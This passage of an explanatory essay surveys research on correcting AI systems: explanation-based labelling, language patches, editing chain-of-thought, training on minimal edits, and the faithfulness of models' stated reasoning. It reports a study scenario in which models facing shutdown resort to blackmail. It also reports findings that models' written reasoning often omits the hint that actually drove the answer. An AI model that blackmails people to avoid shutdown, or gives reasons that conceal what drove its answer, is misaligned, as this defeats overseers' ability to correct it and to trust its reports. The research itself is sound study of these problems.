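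The literal reading also wasn't always the best rule. One person labelled a couple as married because "husband" came right before the first name. That rule was 13.6% accurate, while the same rule applied to the second name was 66.2% accurate. When Hancock and colleagues changed one element of a correctly parsed rule at a time, they found a more accurate version 57% of the time. Replacing the literal rule with a similar one works better for facts about language than for preferences. If Alice says "messages from my boss go to Project", a rule about messages to her boss might score well on old mail and still be wrong.

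The advantage over labels also varied. On marriages, even 3,000 labels gave an F1 of only 41.8, but on proteins 300 labels were enough to beat the explanations. The people who provided the explanations were not typical users. Graduate students explained the marriages, biomedical annotators explained the proteins, and the disease explanations were translated into English from existing program code. Most explanations that failed used a phrasing the parser didn't recognise. *Teach me how to Label* (2021) replaced this kind of parser with a neural network that translates text into rules, partly so that people could phrase their explanations more loosely.

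### Patches and remembered corrections

By 2022, language models could apply a sentence directly. Murty and colleagues called such sentences language patches. For Alice's sorter, a patch might read "if the message is about the pool, it belongs in Sports". The model estimates the probability g that the patch applies to a message and mixes two predictions:

prediction = g × (prediction with the patch) + (1 − g) × (original prediction)

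If g is 0.8, and the probability of Sports is 0.95 with the patch and 0.30 without it, the combined probability is 0.82. The patch is therefore a soft constraint, and it has little effect on messages it doesn't seem to apply to.

In the same year, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues described TeachMe, which answers science questions and shows the chain of beliefs behind each answer. When a user corrects a false belief, TeachMe stores the correction and adds it to the model's context for similar questions, without retraining. This memory has the same strengths and risks as the one Steinmann and colleagues built for concept corrections.

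### Talking a program into shape

In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025), 20 competitive soccer players who were not programmers taught a system a tactic using a mixed-reality headset. Each player acted out the tactic twice while describing it aloud. A model that processes images and text wrote a program from the recordings. The system then showed what it had learned in a flow chart and through an avatar that performed the tactic and gave its reasons aloud. The players corrected the flow chart and the performance by speaking and marking what was wrong.

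Completeness measured how much of the player's own flow chart also appeared in the system's. Correctness was the score the player gave the avatar's performances against a fixed list of requirements. Before feedback, completeness averaged 76.6% and correctness 70.3%. Sixteen players then gave one round of feedback, three gave two and one gave none. Completeness rose by 16.7 percentage points (p = 0.03), while correctness rose by 6.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

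The result for completeness is encouraging but tentative, because it covers only 12 players, the test was one-sided, and changes varied widely between people (standard deviation 36.5 points). Seven of the 20 players improved on neither measure. For four of them, the program got stuck waiting for a condition that never came true, and the system couldn't report which condition it was. In two cases, the model deleted parts of the tactic because it no longer had the original recording when it made the repair. When one player ended their feedback with "Okay, we can stop here", the model cut the program short.

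How people explained themselves also seemed to matter. Among the ten players whose first programs scored above 80% on correctness or completeness, nine had stated the purpose of their actions and seven had described what to do if things went differently. A system that accepts free-form speech may therefore work better for people who are good at teaching.

In this system, the flow chart comes from the code that controls the avatar, so correcting the chart leads to a change in the code. A language model's written reasoning has no such guaranteed link to its behaviour.

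### Editing the reasoning itself

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which displays these steps as a tree. Users can add, rewrite or delete steps, and Hippo pauses to show them a question where their preferences or circumstances might matter. It then replaces the original reasoning with the edited version, which the model uses to write its answer.

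Sixteen people used Hippo and a plain version that let them edit the same kind of reasoning as running text. They discussed everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the plain version, and their awareness of the model's assumptions at 6.25 and 4.69. Satisfaction with the answers did not differ significantly.

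People could edit, but they made few edits. With the plain version, only four people typed in anything about their own experience or opinions, and one said, "I don't know where to start." With Hippo, everyone answered its questions, but people rarely changed the tree in other ways. Pang and colleagues did not systematically analyse how the feedback affected the model, so the ratings show only that people felt more in control.

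Other studies have tested whether such edits improve answers. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) divides the model's reasoning into steps that a user can check separately. When the user corrects a step, the model keeps the steps before it and regenerates the rest. The format did not reduce accuracy on mathematical problems, and users found it more useful and easier to use than ordinary reasoning. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, 2025) lets users remove steps and add their own premises, and reports accuracy up to 24 percentage points higher than without interaction. But a user who adds a correct premise has solved part of the problem, so the gain reflects the user's knowledge as well as the interface.

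*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more informative comparison, between editing a model's reasoning and pointing out the mistake in chat. In chat, a model may admit its mistake and then repeat it. When a user edits the reasoning instead, the program highlights the edited text, removes most of what followed it and hides numbers from the old solution. A second model condenses the result into a new prompt, which the program sends without the old conversation. On 20,000 difficult science and mathematics questions, the model solved 54.2% unaided. After one round of correction, the total solved was 65.2% with chat and 74.9% with editing. After four rounds, it was 80.4% with chat and 86.7% with editing.

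A program with access to the reference solutions supplied most of these corrections. On 200 problems that the model had initially failed, it reached 150 solutions within four rounds, compared with 172 for students, so it was a reasonable stand-in for capable people. This comparison provides little evidence about users who give wrong corrections. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may follow a mistaken edit and justify the result.

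### Training on the edits

These interfaces fix one answer and leave the model unchanged. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, trained a model on corrections to its own reasoning. The model had to follow instructions about how to reason, such as using a particular language or avoiding commas. An editor found the first place where the reasoning broke the instruction and replaced as little text as possible, on average fewer than two tokens (words or pieces of words). The model continued from there, and the editor repeated the process until the reasoning followed the instruction.

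Training then minimised

− log π(y* | s)

where s is the text up to the mistake, y* is the replacement and π is the probability the model gives it. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.7. A second term kept the model close to its original behaviour on the text between edits.

The table shows how often the model followed the instructions, and its accuracy on olympiad mathematics problems without them. All figures are percentages.

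| Training | Instructions seen in training | New instructions | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Imitating the whole corrected text | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Imitating whole responses by GPT-5 | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| A reward for following the instruction | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits only, collected once | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits only, renewed during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The second and fifth rows use the same corrected texts and differ only in what the model learns from them. In the second, it learns to imitate everything the editor left alone as well as the replacements, while in the fifth it learns only from the replacements. Not treating unedited text as approved worked much better, as it did with unmarked features in a picture.

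The editor consisted of scripts and GPT-5, and it kept editing until no violation remained. A person would probably stop earlier and sometimes "correct" a step that was right. The instructions were also easy to check. In a harder test, Yakovleva and colleagues trained the model to draft a response, review it and revise it. Of 631 first drafts that broke a requirement, the model flagged and revised only 18%, though 62% of those revisions worked. The main difficulty was finding the mistake, and a user could help with that.

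Ordinary chat logs contain far more human feedback than these experiments, but that feedback is harder to use. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Liu and colleagues found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer. They had a stronger model rewrite the answer using the complaint, but the result was not necessarily better than what the stronger model produced without the complaint. Training on such feedback improved results on one benchmark but not on a harder one. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues, more favourably, that users supply information a language model cannot detect. Liu and colleagues studied complaints about answers, not explanations. A complaint like "That's wrong" doesn't identify a faulty step, so an edit to the reasoning could be more useful, but only if the edited step affected the answer.

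### When the stated reason is not the real one

Researchers often test the faithfulness of written reasoning by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 models with 498 questions. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

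Users who see only the final answer learn even less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning referred to the hint but the visible answer did not, and in another 11.8% neither did. The visible answer therefore gave users no sign of what to correct in about two-thirds of the cases. Such omissions also occur without planted hints. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model's knowledge of a real person overrode the user's explicit request, and nothing in its reasoning showed this.

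A model's reasoning can leave out the real cause of its answer and still affect that answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning influenced by a hint that the reasoning never mentioned, and gave it to the same model without the hint. The more of the reasoning they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small steps, so a user who corrected one would leave the others in place.

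Conversely, a stated reason may have almost no effect. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which an AI system is about to be shut down and some models resort to blackmail. The models often wrote about their own survival, but removing those sentences hardly changed the decision. The researchers also inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail. The plan in the surrounding text shifted in about 65% of cases, but the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself at that point reduced blackmail much more, and some eliminated it.

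Users might have more influence on a model's reasoning if the interface let them choose among several continuations written by the model, rather than type in their own sentences.

Zhou and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because their edits clearly changed the answers. The difference may be due to the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. Filing an email doesn't require written steps the way a hard physics problem does, so Alice's sorter could easily write reasons that don't affect its choice.

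### Did the behaviour change, or only the words?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a simple check of whether a single reasoning step matters, which is to replace the step with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the step is considered irrelevant. This can mislead, because models often bring back a removed idea later in the reasoning, as Macar and colleagues found. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models self-consistent, instead describes changing the input factor presented as decisive in the reasoning, then checking whether the model behaves as the reasoning implies.

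Running such a test before and after a correction would show what the correction did. Suppose Alice tells a sorter based on a language model to ignore "Monday". The tester takes new messages that contain the word, makes a copy of each with "Thursday" instead, and has the sorter file both. The effect of the word is

effect = share filed under Project with "Monday" − share filed under Project with "Thursday"

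The table shows possible results, with invented numbers.

| | Reasoning cites "Monday" | Project, with "Monday" | Project, with "Thursday" | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 80% | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| After, if the behaviour changed | 5% | 42% | 40% | 2 points |
| After, if only the words changed | 5% | 88% | 40% | 48 points |

Alice would see the same thing in the last two rows, because "Monday" disappears from the sorter's explanation either way. If the effect was near zero before the correction, "Monday" was never the reason, and she was correcting a fault that existed only in the explanation.

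The tester should also try a dummy correction, such as telling the sorter to ignore a word that has no influence. If that reduces the effect of "Monday" just as much, the content of Alice's correction made no difference, as with the random marks in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments.

With 100 pairs of messages, the standard error is about 6 or 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a 48-point effect from a 2-point one, but most single corrections have effects much smaller than 48 points. Measuring an effect to within one point would take about 5,000 pairs, far more messages containing "Monday" than Alice is likely to have.
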